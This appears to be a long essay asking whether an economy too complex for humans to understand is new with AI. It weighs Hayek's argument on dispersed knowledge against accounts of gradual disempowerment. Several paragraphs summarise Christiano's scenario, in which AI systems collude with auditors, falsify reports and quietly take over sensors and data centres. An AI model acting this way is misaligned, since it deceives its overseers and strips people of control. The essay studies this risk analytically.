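# Whether an economy too complex for human comprehension is new with AI

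## The claim that an AI-run economy would be beyond human understanding

According to some arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), the economy will become too complex for people to understand once AI systems run it, and people will then lose the power to steer it. This is one of several scenarios in which humanity loses control of its affairs slowly and without a fight. But nobody understands the economy now, a point economists have made since the 1940s, often in praise of markets. Either the warning describes something that has always been true, or AI would take away some kind of understanding that has always existed in markets.

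The systems at issue are AI agents. The economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, uses the term for any AI system that acts with delegated authority, so it describes a system's role more than its software. A program that recommends a supplier becomes an agent in this sense when the firm lets it place the order. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) borrows an example from the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman, in which somebody gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The agent has to make its own plan, which will involve dealing with other people and firms.

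A decision rule is opaque when people cannot translate it into reasons they can check. Current AI systems learn their rules from data instead of having programmers write them. When such a system rejects a loan application, engineers can record its inputs, internal activity and output, but Brunnermeier explains that they often cannot turn this record into a faithful account of the reasons for the rejection. Opacity also depends on who wants the explanation. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) treats it as a relation between a person and a system, and reserves the term "shallow opacity" for cases where a bank tells a customer only that the system has decided, although the bank could find out the reasons. In the harder case, the bank cannot find them out either.

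The worry that the economy could become incomprehensible has spread beyond the AI safety researchers who first wrote about it. In August 2026, at the Jackson Hole symposium for central bankers, Brunnermeier showed a slide with the historian Yuval Noah Harari's prediction that within a decade "no human on the planet will understand the financial system." Harari's statement is a prediction, and the argument for the claim dates back to January 2025.

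### Where comprehension comes into gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe in which humans lose their influence over the economy, culture and states without any AI system seizing power. People and institutions hand over work and decisions to AI piece by piece, each time for a sensible local reason. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become irreversible. A version appeared later that year as a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

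The argument starts from the observation that large social systems serve people fairly well at present, and it offers two explanations. People steer these systems explicitly, when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. The systems also serve people implicitly, because they need human labour and human thought in order to function at all. A state that needs educated workers and willing soldiers has a reason to run schools and extend political rights, whatever its rulers happen to feel about the population. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that readers will underrate the implicit part, since nobody has ever seen a society without it. (Shopping sits on both sides of their line. They list consumer choice among the explicit controls, but they also count the preferences that ordinary purchases reveal as part of what drives the economy implicitly.)

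The economy depends on people as both workers and consumers. They earn money by making things for other people and spend it on things that other people make. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and labour's share has been around 60% for more than a century. AI could break this link between earning and spending. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to tasks that the machines could not do. If AI did nearly all cognitive work better than people, workers would have no such tasks to move to. They would lose their wages and then their purchasing power, and firms would no longer have a reason to make what they want. Competition also pushes firms to delegate decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers to AI, because a firm that insists on close human oversight will be slower than one that does not.

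Kulveit and colleagues' argument first involves human comprehension when they consider how bad things could get. In the milder outcome, relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on capital income or government transfers while their share of economic influence shrinks. In the severe one, absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. Three mechanisms could lead to the severe outcome. AI systems could outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials. Markets could stop supplying costly human goods once human customers account for too little of the demand. And people could lose the ability to take part in economic decisions "at any level", because financial markets move too fast for them and because "the complexity of AI-driven economic systems might exceed human comprehension". In that case, people could not make informed economic decisions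 or regulate the economy effectively. They would depend on a system they could neither understand nor affect, as cattle do on an industrial farm.

This passage is three sentences long, comes last in its list, and is hedged with "might". The paper's argument does not depend on it. Even if everyone could read every decision of every AI agent, with full and honest reasons attached, the disempowerment would still happen, because workers without wages would still have none and firms would still have stopped trying to attract them.

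If true, the comprehension claim would undermine the obvious remedies for lost wages, which are to tax the profits of AI firms, give everybody an income and regulate the rest. An income would restore some influence, because buying a bag of coffee affects what firms produce however little the buyer knows about coffee. A boycott requires more knowledge, since the boycotters have to know which company did what. Regulators need to know still more, including which practice causes which harm and what will happen if they forbid it. If nobody can find these things out, people may keep their votes and much of their money but be unable to use either very effectively. Kulveit and colleagues don't make this argument explicitly, but other parts of their paper fit it. They doubt that people could closely oversee AI labour, given its speed, scale and complexity. They make a similar claim about law, in which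 AI systems draft legislation that citizens cannot navigate without AI help. One of their proposed remedies is to require that AI systems, or what they produce, be highly understandable to people.

The claim also bears on a common objection to such scenarios. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that they show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, when the history of technology is full of people who organise, resist and change its course. This seems right about wages, because people who have lost their jobs know it and can vote. It has less force against a loss of comprehension. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Gradual disempowerment*, imagines government officials who want to change what the AI systems behind key services are doing, but realise that they don't understand those systems well enough to succeed.

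*Gradual Disempowerment* gives little reason, however, to think that the economy would become too complex for people to understand. On the difficulty of overseeing AI labour, it cites *What failure looks like* (2019), in which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that machine learning will make society much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime, than goals that are hard to measure, such as reducing actual crime. In his account, people notice the gap and correct the measure for a while, but as the whole system becomes more complex, correcting it becomes too hard for human reasoning, and people leave that to trial and error as well.

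### Christiano's automated economy

Two years later Christiano turned the idea into a story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). Outer alignment is the problem of giving an AI system an objective that matches what people really want. Christiano presents the story as a scenario rather than a forecast. Compared with what he expects, alignment is somewhat harder, society handles AI more competently, and the result is worse. He guesses that the story sits at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count.

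Christiano's scenario begins with a boom in which machine learning runs factories, warehouses, shipping and construction. It also helps design new factories and the robots that go in them, and it steers investment with forecasts and audits it produces. Investors are terrified of missing out. Nobody knows whether the boom is a bubble, but huge solar farms are visibly going up. Christiano says that at this point, everything still more or less makes sense to people.

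In an AI-run economy, decisions become harder to evaluate. Engineers can no longer train a system to produce factory designs that look good to a human judge, because the judge does not know what the robots in the factory are doing or why one design is better than another. The case for an investment rests on strange claims about where the economy will be in six months. People therefore judge by results, such as Amazon paying its shareholders, customers liking the products, and investment accounts growing.

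Early on, results can be misleading. An AI financial adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports excellent quarterly results with no revenue behind them. People fix these faults fairly easily. They penalise systems for frauds that are discovered later, audit the auditors, and install so many sensors that anyone who corrupts one camera still has to deal with a hundred others.

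The repairs work, and the world keeps getting more complicated. Automated factories now mostly make components for other automated factories. Research systems produce machines that people can test but mostly cannot explain, and academics study the machines instead of contributing to them. Chief executives decide how to delegate, but they need talking points from AI assistants to sound as if they understand their companies. People could still shut everything down and let experts work out what is going on. But a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, and life is good anyway, with beautiful new homes and great products.

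Safety, like production, becomes too complex for people to understand. Drones become capable of crimes that nobody can trace to an owner, and governments solve the problem with new rules and surveillance. No human really understands how the rules work, but people know they are safe, just as they know the treaties between states work because no one is dying.

Late in the story, an investigator can take a factory apart and find only incomprehensible robots and components. People can follow a piece of machinery along the supply chain, but they cannot tell what it is for. To learn whether a factory makes widgets or weapons, they have to ask another AI system, whose training has by then favoured whatever keeps problems from showing up. Watchdogs still raise alarms, but nobody can tell the true ones from the false ones. Eventually the systems for detecting problems fail without any report showing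 it. Machines take over the sensors and data centres, the records show good news indefinitely, and the humans are dead or powerless.

In this story, people stop understanding the economy long before the disaster. In between, they are healthier and happier in every way they can measure, so their ignorance does no visible harm. But they can no longer tell whether outcomes are good or only reported as good, and this becomes deadly because the AI systems are optimizing for good reports. Someone who expects researchers to solve outer alignment could accept most of the story without worrying about the ending. Gradual disempowerment is harder to dismiss for this reason, because every AI system may do exactly what its owner asked while the economy as a whole drifts away from human interests.

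Christiano's story is set in a world where the strange period lasts about three years, though his own guess runs from three to thirty. He thinks a much slower version would be significantly less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk on the same theme, he gives two reasons why the world would become so hard to follow. First, AI systems will be numerous and fast, and will have seen far more data about their own domains than any person has. Second, whoever deploys an AI system today often has to understand it quite well, but AI may take over the work of understanding too.

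### The Hayekian reply

Halfway through the story, Christiano remarks that even in 2020 most people had already grown numb to not understanding most of what happens in the world. A sceptic could go further, drawing on "The Use of Knowledge in Society", the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay against central planning, and argue that no person or planner has ever understood a market economy, yet market economies have worked. On this view, an AI economy that nobody understands would be nothing new, and people would not be losing an understanding they once had.

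The premise is strong. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) reduces Hayek's case to two conditions: no single mind ever holds all the data that a rational allocation of resources requires, and a large part of those data is local knowledge, which Hayek called knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place. Such knowledge often changes too quickly for a central office to gather and use. According to a VoxEU column, Hayek considered markets superior precisely because they made the best use of dispersed knowledge, with prices passing on what distant strangers need to know.

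But dispersed knowledge is still knowledge that somebody has. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of coffee, although they use it to make a point about wages. A consumer in a rich country can reliably buy coffee thanks to farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers, baristas and countless others, most of them looking after their own interests. No one has a central understanding of this trade, because no single person or body knows in detail how all of it works. The trade has distributed understanding instead, meaning that some person understands each part. The farmer knows why she is picking this week and not next, and a shipping clerk knows why the container went through one port and not another. If the coffee stops arriving or starts making people ill, an investigator can trace the chain back and find somebody at each stop who can give her reasons. Brunnermeier calls this collective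 understanding, or societal understanding where the group is a whole society, and adds that it depends on people having good grounds to trust the institutions that connect them.

The Hayekian reply fully answers the complaint that central understanding would be lost. If Kulveit and colleagues meant only that, their third mechanism would describe the world as it already is. Their phrase "at any level" suggests that they meant more, and Christiano's story clearly goes further. People in his story also trace a supply chain back, but at every stage they find machinery and nobody who can tell them what it is for.

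Suppose AI agents take over the coffee trade one job at a time. One agent schedules the picking, another books the ships, and a third sets the price in the shop. Coffee still reaches the shop, and it may well be cheaper and better. If people at each firm can find out why their agent chose as it did, as the bank with the shallowly opaque system could, distributed understanding survives the change. If the agents are opaque to everyone, the investigator who asks about the port gets a log of computations or a fluent explanation she cannot check. No one understands the whole trade in either case, and the person drinking the coffee would notice no difference. It remains to be asked whether AI agents would really leave no one who understands the parts of an economy, and whether an economy needs such people if it never needed anyone to understand the whole.

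## How markets work without anyone understanding the whole

Most discussions of how an economy can run when nobody understands all of it start from Hayek's short essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek was arguing against economists who thought a central authority could plan production at least as well as markets organise it, so he had to show what markets do that such an authority could not. His answer relies throughout on people who understand their own small part of the economy, which makes the essay awkward support for the claim that human understanding never mattered.

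### What a planner would have to know

Hayek starts with an imaginary planner who knows every relevant fact: what resources exist, what people can make with them, and how much everybody wants each product. For this planner, running the economy is a mathematical problem, and economists had already worked out what a solution must look like. Suppose a foundry would need three extra tonnes of copper to make up for losing a tonne of tin, while a wire works would need only two. If the wire works gives the foundry a tonne of tin for two and a half tonnes of copper, both gain. In the best plan no such swaps remain, because tin and copper trade off at the same rate everywhere.

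No real society faces this problem, he says, because no single person has, or could have, all the facts the planner would need. Those facts are spread among many people, whose knowledge is incomplete and often contradictory. The real problem is how to use resources well when no one knows all the facts about them.

Hayek counts any decision about how to use resources as planning, so a café owner who orders next week's milk is a planner. He and his opponents disagreed about whether one authority should plan for the whole economy or many competing people should each make their own plans. He thinks which system is more efficient depends mainly on which makes fuller use of what people already know.

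Hayek concedes that a panel of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, although somebody would still have to choose the experts. But much useful knowledge is local rather than scientific, and it gives nearly everyone some advantage over everyone else. A shipper makes a living by finding cargo for tramp steamers (ships without a fixed route) that would otherwise sail empty or half full. An estate agent knows about opportunities that will be gone next week. An arbitrageur notices that something is cheaper in one town than in another, and profits by moving it. Hayek complains that educated people look down on this sort of work, even though knowing about an idle machine or a surplus stock is as useful to society as knowing a better production technique.

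Having all these people report what they know to a central office wouldn't work, partly because the facts keep changing. If the facts stayed the same, the office could draw up one good plan and keep to it for years. The office would also have to rely on statistics, which group things together even when the differences between them matter. A count of available ships, for example, treats a ship in the right port the same as one three weeks away.

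Hayek also thinks economists forget about such details because they look at national totals, which move slowly, and suppose that an economy more or less runs itself once the factories are built. In his view, the totals are steady because people make deliberate adjustments every day, such as when one supplier steps in at once after another fails to deliver.

Hayek concludes that decisions should rest with "the man on the spot". This person knows his own surroundings but almost nothing about the rest of the world, where practically any event might bear on what he should do. Hayek answers that he needs to know very little about those events. It doesn't matter to him why screws of one size have become scarce, only how much harder they are to get than the other things he could use, which he can learn from the price.

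### A tin mine closes

Hayek illustrates this with an example in which a new use for tin appears somewhere in the world, or a source of it disappears. Users everywhere begin to economise, though hardly any of them know which of the two happened. He gives no figures, but invented ones make it easier to see how this works.

Suppose three buyers together use 1,000 tonnes of tin a year at $20,000 a tonne. A cannery takes 500 tonnes to coat steel cans, a solder maker takes 300, and a pewter workshop takes 200. Then a mine that produced 100 tonnes a year floods and closes, and no other mine can expand in time. At the old price the buyers still want 1,000 tonnes, but there are only 900. A dealer who used to buy from the mine now has more orders than metal, so he keeps raising his price until orders no longer exceed his stock.

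When the price of tin reaches $23,000, the owner of the pewter workshop starts to lose money on her cheapest tankards. She knows the pubs that buy them won't pay more, so she stops making them. The manager of the cannery has a machine that coats steel with lacquer instead of tin, and it has been half idle since the spring. At $24,000, it becomes cheaper to use that machine for his milk-powder tins. The solder maker has always thrown away the waste that forms on top of molten solder. At $25,000, it pays to hire someone to recover the tin from it.

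| Price per tonne | Who cuts back | Tonnes saved | Shortage left |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | Nobody | 0 | 100 |
| $23,000 | Pewter workshop | 40 | 60 |
| $24,000 | Cannery | 50 | 10 |
| $25,000 | Solder maker | 10 | 0 |

The price stops rising at $25,000 a tonne, and the buyers now use the 900 tonnes available. None of them needs to know about the flood. If the mine had stayed open and an electronics firm had instead found a new use for 100 tonnes, and was willing to pay well over $25,000 a tonne, the price would have risen by the same steps and the same people would have made the same cuts.

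A ministry that wanted to get this result by giving orders would have to know about the pubs, the half-idle machine and the waste, but its statistics record only how much tin each firm bought. It might reasonably tell everyone to cut back by a tenth. The cannery would then save 50 tonnes, as before, but the solder maker would have to save 30 instead of 10, and doing without each of the extra 20 would cost it more than $25,000. The workshop would save only 20 tonnes and go on putting another 20 into tankards that don't earn back the value of the metal.

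The ministry could ask the firms what they can spare, but each has a reason to say it can spare nothing. In *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, an essay on Soviet planning, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012) remarks that people will lie to planners about their resources and abilities, and that mathematics offers no good way of dealing with this. In the market, the cannery manager can order less tin without telling anyone about his machine.

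News of the shortage spreads because people's "fields of vision", as Hayek calls them, overlap. The dealer can see the mine and the cannery. The cannery manager can see the dealer and the firm that sells him lacquer. When he orders more lacquer, its price may rise, and a furniture maker who never thinks about tin may start using less varnish. The effects reach the substitutes for tin, and then the substitutes for those substitutes. They also spread between countries. If tin costs $25,000 in Rotterdam and $22,000 in Penang, and shipping it costs $500, an arbitrageur will keep shipping it to Rotterdam until the gap has shrunk to about $500. The whole field therefore behaves as one market even though nobody surveys all of it.

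Hayek compares a producer who watches prices to an engineer who watches a few dials. The political scientist Henry Farrell gives a more recent example in *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023). Car battery makers need to know what lithium costs, but not how to mine it.

Hayek expects the adjustments to be imperfect, and more so where prices are slow to change. He also allows that a single mind with all the information might conceivably reach the same result. Most people in the market can ignore why a price has changed, but someone has to look into the causes, because they matter more for a long investment than for this week's order. Before the cannery manager buys a second lacquering machine, he will want to know whether tin is expensive because of a flood, which may be over by next year, or because of a new industry that will last.

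Leonard Read (1958) turned the argument into a popular essay, *I, Pencil*, narrated by a pencil. The pencil's cedar comes from California and Oregon and its graphite from Ceylon, and the brass, lacquer and eraser also have long histories. American factories made about one and a half billion pencils a year, yet Read says no single person knew how to make one, not even the president of the pencil company. Millions of people each contributed a little know-how, most of them without thinking about pencils, and no "master mind" directed the work.

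### Predicting patterns but not details

Hayek later considered how much an economist can know about such a system. In "The Theory of Complex Phenomena" (1964) and his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), he argued that an economist can explain the principle on which a market works and predict the general pattern of what it will do, but cannot predict the details.

The reason is how an economy's parts connect, as well as how many there are. A jar of gas has far more molecules than the world has people, yet physicists can predict its pressure from averages, without knowing where any one molecule is. Hayek uses the scientist Warren Weaver's term "organized complexity" for cases where averages are not enough, because the outcome depends on how particular parts connect. The three tin buyers are a small example. Replacing them with three average buyers would leave out the half-idle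 machine, and with it the reason the shortage nearly ended at $24,000.

Hayek's own illustration is a ball game between players of about equal skill. To predict the score, a scientist would need to know the state of every player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles from moment to moment, and nobody can find that out. But a spectator who knows the rules of various games will soon see which one they are playing and what sorts of moves to expect. Similarly, an economist who hears about the flooded mine can predict that tin will become more expensive, that users will economise and that some will switch to substitutes. She can't predict a price of $25,000 or the end of the cheap tankards. Hayek found the same idea among sixteenth-century Spanish scholastics, who held that the exact "mathematical price" of a thing depended on so many circumstances that only God could know it.

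In 1974 Hayek thought modern computers could do the calculations for a planned economy easily enough if someone could collect the facts. Shalizi shows that the calculations are harder than he thought. The Soviet Union had some 12 million distinct products around 1983, and a usable plan has to treat a winter coat in Smolensk as a different item from the same coat in Moscow. With only a thousand locations, that makes 12 billion quantities to settle. By the best guarantees known in 2012, the number of steps needed to compute a plan grew roughly as the number of quantities raised to the power 3.5, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long (1,000 to the power 3.5 is about 3.2 × 10¹⁰). A computer that could plan for 12 million quantities in one second would need about a thousand years for 12 billion.

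Better algorithms and faster machines can shrink that number, so it is a weaker barrier than the missing facts. A planner with unlimited computing power would still have to learn about the pubs and the lacquering machine, and whether AI could collect such facts is a separate question. Shalizi also considers splitting the calculation among many computers, each of which would mostly ignore the others. Each computer would be very like a firm, and the mismatches between their plans would be very like the disorder of a market.

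Hayek drew a political moral from all this. People who believe that they can shape society as a craftsman shapes an object will do harm, because they lack the knowledge they would need. They should act more like gardeners, who provide good conditions and let the plants grow. If he is right, then some of the control that people fear losing to AI was never available to them. But gardeners do have to know something about plants, and Hayek thought that he knew a good deal about economies. His main illustration in the lecture is unemployment, which he blames on distorted prices and wages, while admitting that nobody could calculate which wages would cure it. (By his own account, the majority of economists disregarded this explanation. A theory that predicts only patterns is hard to test against its rivals, though he insists that such predictions can turn out false.)

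### The reply, premise by premise

Hayek wrote about people and planners, not AI agents, so others have to construct the Hayekian reply from his work.

1. A change can take away some understanding of the economy only if somebody had that understanding before.
2. No person or body has ever had a central understanding of a market economy.
3. Market economies have served people reasonably well all the same.
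4. At each point in the economy, it matters only that whoever or whatever decides there responds suitably to local facts and to prices. It doesn't matter whether a person makes the decision or whether any person understands it.
5. Therefore, an economy of AI agents that nobody understands would not deprive people of any understanding that matters.

Without premise 4, the argument still shows that AI agents cannot deprive people of central understanding. Markets have long worked without it, so its absence can't by itself be what would make an AI economy dangerous. The claim that the future economy will be too complex for a human to understand does not, on its own, describe a new harm.

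The conclusion goes further than this and depends on premise 4. Someone could agree with the whole 1945 essay and still worry that AI agents will remove the people who understand the parts. The good record of markets doesn't settle whether that worry is justified, because it comes from economies in which people made nearly all the decisions. It shows that an economy can work without central understanding when it has plenty of distributed understanding, but not that it can work without either.

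People who give the Hayekian reply seldom state premise 4, but it has some merit. Suppose the cannery manager hands purchasing to an AI agent. The agent takes account of the price of tin and the half-idle machine, and orders 50 tonnes less once the price reaches $24,000. The dealer can't tell the difference, and the market still settles at $25,000. If the agent buys badly, the cannery loses money and has a reason to replace it. Hayek quotes the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's view that civilisation advances as people become able to do more things without thinking about them. Hayek adds that people constantly use rules and symbols they don't understand, and benefit from knowledge they don't have.

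Hayek also says that the people whom prices guide "usually do not know why they are made to do what they do", but he is talking about distant causes. The owner of the pewter workshop knows why she stopped making cheap tankards, even though she doesn't know why tin went up. Everyone in Hayek's example knows the reasons for their own decisions in this way. The owner would not if her purchasing agent had made the decision and she could not find out its reasons.

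Hayek's reasoning gives no special place to human beings on efficiency grounds. He argues that decisions should rest with the "man on the spot" because he has the relevant knowledge. If an AI agent came to know more about a cannery than its manager did, the same reasoning would favour leaving the decision to the agent. Someone who wants to keep the manager in charge needs a further reason besides Hayek's case against planning.

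But Hayek also cared about things other than efficiency. In his account, the purpose of the market is to serve people's ends, "whose relative importance only these individuals know". The pubs' refusal to pay more for a tankard counts in the tin market because it reflects what some people want. Even if machines made every purchase, the wants would still have to come from people, or it would mean nothing to say that resources were used well. (In these terms, Kulveit and colleagues' worry about wages is that people will still want things but have no money to make their wants count.) Towards the end of the essay, Hayek also says that even the fiercest critics of existing society value people's freedom to choose their own pursuits and so use their own knowledge and skill. A manager whose agent does the buying has less use for that knowledge and skill.

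Read makes a similar point in *I, Pencil*, where he says that neither the graphite miner nor the logger "can be dispensed with". In 1958 this was a point about know-how, since only people had any. Read drew from it the lesson that we should have faith in free people. If machines had the know-how, one could still argue for leaving them alone to make pencils, but that would be a different argument and would have little to do with anyone's freedom.

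Premise 2 also needs more care than it usually gets. Nobody has ever understood the whole economy in detail, but Hayek says that economists do understand the general principle, and that each step in their explanation relies on "facts of everyday experience". The economist who hears about the mine knows what the workshop owner will tend to do, because she can imagine running a workshop. She has less to go on when the buyers are AI agents. An agent instructed to maximise profit will probably economise on tin too, and may do so more reliably than a person, but the economist would have to check this by observing agents because she could no longer rely on her knowledge of people. Hayek also notes that competition produces its characteristic results only among a fairly large number of people. If a thousand firms delegate their purchasing to copies of one AI model, it isn't clear that they still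 count as a thousand separate buyers.

So AI could take away both the people who understand the parts and the rough understanding of the whole that Hayek thought a good gardener would have. The reply doesn't account for the second loss.

### Shalizi and Farrell's older monsters

Hayek called the price system a "marvel", and says that he chose the word to shock readers out of taking it for granted. It is possible to accept most of his description and be horrified instead. Shalizi (2010), in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, a short blog post, argues that the Singularity has already happened. The term usually refers to a future moment at which runaway technology, and AI in particular, transforms human life beyond all prediction. Shalizi thinks that the industrial revolution did this, and that it was over by the end of 1918. Among other things, it created "vast, inhuman distributed systems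 of information-processing, communication and control". He means markets and modern bureaucracies, which in his view treat the people inside them as disposable. He doesn't credit these systems with intelligence or purposes. They do tend to expand, and "drive" is the best word he can find for that. (He introduces the whole idea as a "semi-crank pet notion", and it works better as a provocation than as a theory.)

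In his essay on Soviet planning, Shalizi is close to Hayek on knowledge but far from him on value. He argues that no planner could have computed the Soviet economy, but he also says that Marx's nightmare was right at a fundamental level. Human beings made the market system, yet each of them faces it as "an autonomous and deeply alien force". One of his complaints is that markets respond to demand with money behind it, so the whims of the rich matter more than the needs of the poor. In the tin market, the workshop sensibly saved metal by dropping its cheapest tankards, but the customers with the least to spend went without.

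Farrell and Shalizi (2023) applied the idea to AI in *Behold the AI shoggoth*, an essay for *The Economist*. People who work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, had taken to drawing them as shoggoths, shapeless monsters from a novel by H. P. Lovecraft that rebel against their makers. Farrell and Shalizi replied that people have lived among shoggoths for centuries, in the form of markets, bureaucracies and even electoral democracy. Each of these takes in more human knowledge than any mind could hold and turns it into something simple enough to use, such as a price, an official category or an election result. A language model does the same with an enormous quantity of human writing. In the longer version of the essay, Farrell calls language models the baby of the family. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell (2025) dropped the claim that the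 great transformation ended in 1918 and treated AI as the latest stage of a transformation that is still going on.

Farrell reads Hayek as admitting, and even celebrating, that markets are incapable of justice, and as holding that nobody should try to make them account for the people they harm. Farrell agrees that modern life would be impossible without such systems, but he also finds them terrifying, especially for someone who has just lost a job or become entangled in an official process.

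Hayek was impressed by how much a price conveys, while Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, pay more attention to what it leaves out. They take an example from the historian William Cronon's work on nineteenth-century Chicago. To create a national market in grain, traders sorted it into a few broad grades, so that buyers could order wheat without inspecting it. The owners of the grain elevators then found that they could mix good grain with bad until the blend only just qualified for a better grade, and they kept the profit instead of the farmers. The farmers felt robbed, but the system looked technical, and they had trouble explaining what was wrong with it. Farrell and Shalizi expect something similar with AI, where people may know that something they don't like is happening to them but struggle to describe it.

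In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) note that market prices may leave out the harm from carbon emissions unless a state adds it, for instance through a tax. They also blame central banks for reducing the financial economy to a few key variables before 2008, and so paying little attention to the housing market as trouble built up there. Unlike Hayek, who warned against trying to control society, they point to deposit insurance, securities regulators and libel law as institutions that made earlier systems easier to live with, and stress that people had to work hard to get them.

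Farrell and Shalizi's argument also suggests that an incomprehensible AI economy would be nothing new, but it is much less comforting than the Hayekian reply. They agree that nobody has ever understood the market as a whole, but they don't agree that this has been harmless, and they would want to ask whom markets have served "reasonably well". The farmers in Chicago, for example, were hurt by a system they could not explain long before anyone had a computer. If Farrell and Shalizi are right, the age of the problem is a poor reason to stop worrying about it.

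Their comparison, however, covers language models only as summaries of what people have written, not AI agents that take over the buying and selling. In *On Shoggothim* (2023), a post on his blog Three-Toed Sloth, Shalizi himself observes that markets, corporations and states don't just take in the products of human intelligence but "actually run on human beings". Farrell and colleagues likewise argue, at greater length, that markets and bureaucracies would have nothing to work with if people couldn't perceive a changing world, revise their beliefs about it and set themselves new goals. In March 2025 they judged that AI systems were still very far from having such abilities, but that judgement has held up poorly.

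A market run by AI agents would still be vast and inhuman, but it would no longer be made of people, so it would resemble older systems of that kind much less. Farrell pointed out one consequence in a 2023 discussion of bureaucracy. Someone who receives a baffling official decision can, at least in principle, follow the paper trail and make a plausible guess at why the official made it. If a language model made the decision, the trail leads to a process of weighing numbers that he calls "effectively incomprehensible".

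## What it means for understanding to be spread across many people

Distributed understanding has so far meant, roughly, that for every part of a system there is someone who understands it. Someone who follows a paper trail through a bureaucracy, for example, hopes to reach an official who knew why he made the decision. This definition leaves unclear how much a person must know to understand her part, and when people who each understand a part also understand something together.

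Brunnermeier defines both kinds of understanding in his Jackson Hole paper. He circulated it as a working outline, and he calls its policy ideas speculative and its links to existing economic theory exploratory. He wrote it to prepare for "possible adverse scenarios", though he thinks AI's advantages for finance probably outweigh the risks. The reporter Ann Saphir called it "heavy on the philosophical", with few of the equations usual at Jackson Hole. The paper is mainly about asymmetric understanding, in which an AI agent can predict people but they systematically misread it. Its definitions are useful apart from that subject.

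### When a rough map is good enough

Under Brunnermeier's first definition, someone understands a phenomenon, relative to a question, if no further correct detail would change the answer she gets from her representation of the world. He compares the representation to a map. It leaves most things out and groups similar situations together, because neither a person nor a machine could consider every possibility separately.

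He makes this exact in a footnote. A question specifies a quantity *a* that somebody wants to know, a set *I* of changes under which the answer has to hold, and a tolerance ε, the largest error that doesn't matter. A map *M* gives understanding of the question if

‖*a*(*M*, *i*) − *a*(*M*′, *i*)‖ ≤ ε

for every change *i* in the set *I* and every correct refinement *M*′, which is a map that adds true detail to *M*. The left-hand side is the gap between the answer from the rough map and the answer from the more detailed one.

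Suppose a shipping clerk in Brazil has to estimate how many days a container of coffee will take to reach Hamburg, and an error of two days does no harm. (The figures are invented.) On her map, the container waits 4 days at the port, spends 19 days at sea and takes 2 days to clear customs, so she says 25 days. A naval engineer who added ocean currents and the shape of the hull might get 25.6. The difference is well under two days, so the clerk understands how long the journey takes even though she knows nothing about hulls.

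Her colleague also says 25 days, but only because that was last year's average. In ordinary weeks his answer is as good as hers. Now suppose the question also covers a dock strike that lengthens the wait at the port from 4 days to 14. The clerk changes her answer to 35 days, while her colleague, whose map has no port on it, still says 25. He understands the question only when it is limited to ordinary weeks. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. A pattern observed under one policy may no longer hold when the policy changes.

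Understanding shipping or the economy therefore means being able to answer particular questions about it within a particular margin of error. If an error of ten days did no harm, the colleague would count as understanding strikes too. Harari's prediction that no human will understand the financial system is incomplete until someone specifies which questions people will get wrong, and by how much. The prediction is almost certainly true already for questions about next Tuesday's share prices, but probably false for the question of whether a bank that has lost all its capital is in trouble.

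The definition also means that an inspector can never show conclusively that the clerk understands something, because somebody might later find a true detail that overturns her answer. Finding such a detail would show that she doesn't understand it.

The definition doesn't require the one who understands to be human or able to explain anything. Brunnermeier says that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, understood the game more deeply than Lee did. An AI agent could likewise understand the port better than the clerk. But distributed understanding, as used here, depends on what people understand, so it would still fall if the clerk left and nobody could find out how the agent chose its ships.

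### From one person to a group

In Brunnermeier's third definition, a group understands something if its members' partial maps would together pass the same test "when integrated through institutions that each member can justifiably trust." In his slides, he puts this more simply as "it is enough to trust someone who understands". He considers trust justified only if each part has at least one member who understands it, and institutions make it possible to evaluate people's performance, notice when they deviate and impose consequences.

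Either condition can hold without the other. The owners of Chicago's grain elevators knew how to mix good grain with bad, but farmers struggled to show that the owners were doing it, let alone punish them. Brunnermeier gives an example of the reverse. A proof verified by a computer is correct, but he places it outside mathematicians' collective understanding if none of them can grasp it.

Brunnermeier stipulates that societal understanding is an understanding among humans, so an AI agent can't hold one of the parts, even though the definition doesn't say that the members of a group have to be human. He comes closer to giving a reason when he says that a trader who breaks a limit fears dismissal or prosecution, while an AI system responds only to its objectives, training, constraints and information. This isn't decisive, because a court can still fine the firm that deployed the agent, though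 a fine helps only if someone can tell that the agent has deviated.

The idea that people can rely on what others understand is much older than the worry about AI. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig listed things he believed without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of the carburettor. He thought such beliefs could be rational because if B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe something, B has good reasons to believe it too, even if B could never follow A's reasoning.

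But B's reasons show only that A knows what she is talking about, without strengthening the evidence for what she says. A doctor's evidence that a drug works gets no stronger when a thousand patients learn that she has it. Hardwig concludes that a chain of people trusting other people has to end with someone who has the evidence. Otherwise, everyone in the chain may be confident for no good reason.

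His main example is a physics article with 99 authors, which reported 47 sightings of short-lived "charmed" particles. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, after others had spent as long on the equipment. Five groups in different places then analysed the results. Many of the authors didn't know how the team had arrived at a given number in their own article. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to physical theory that the results might require.

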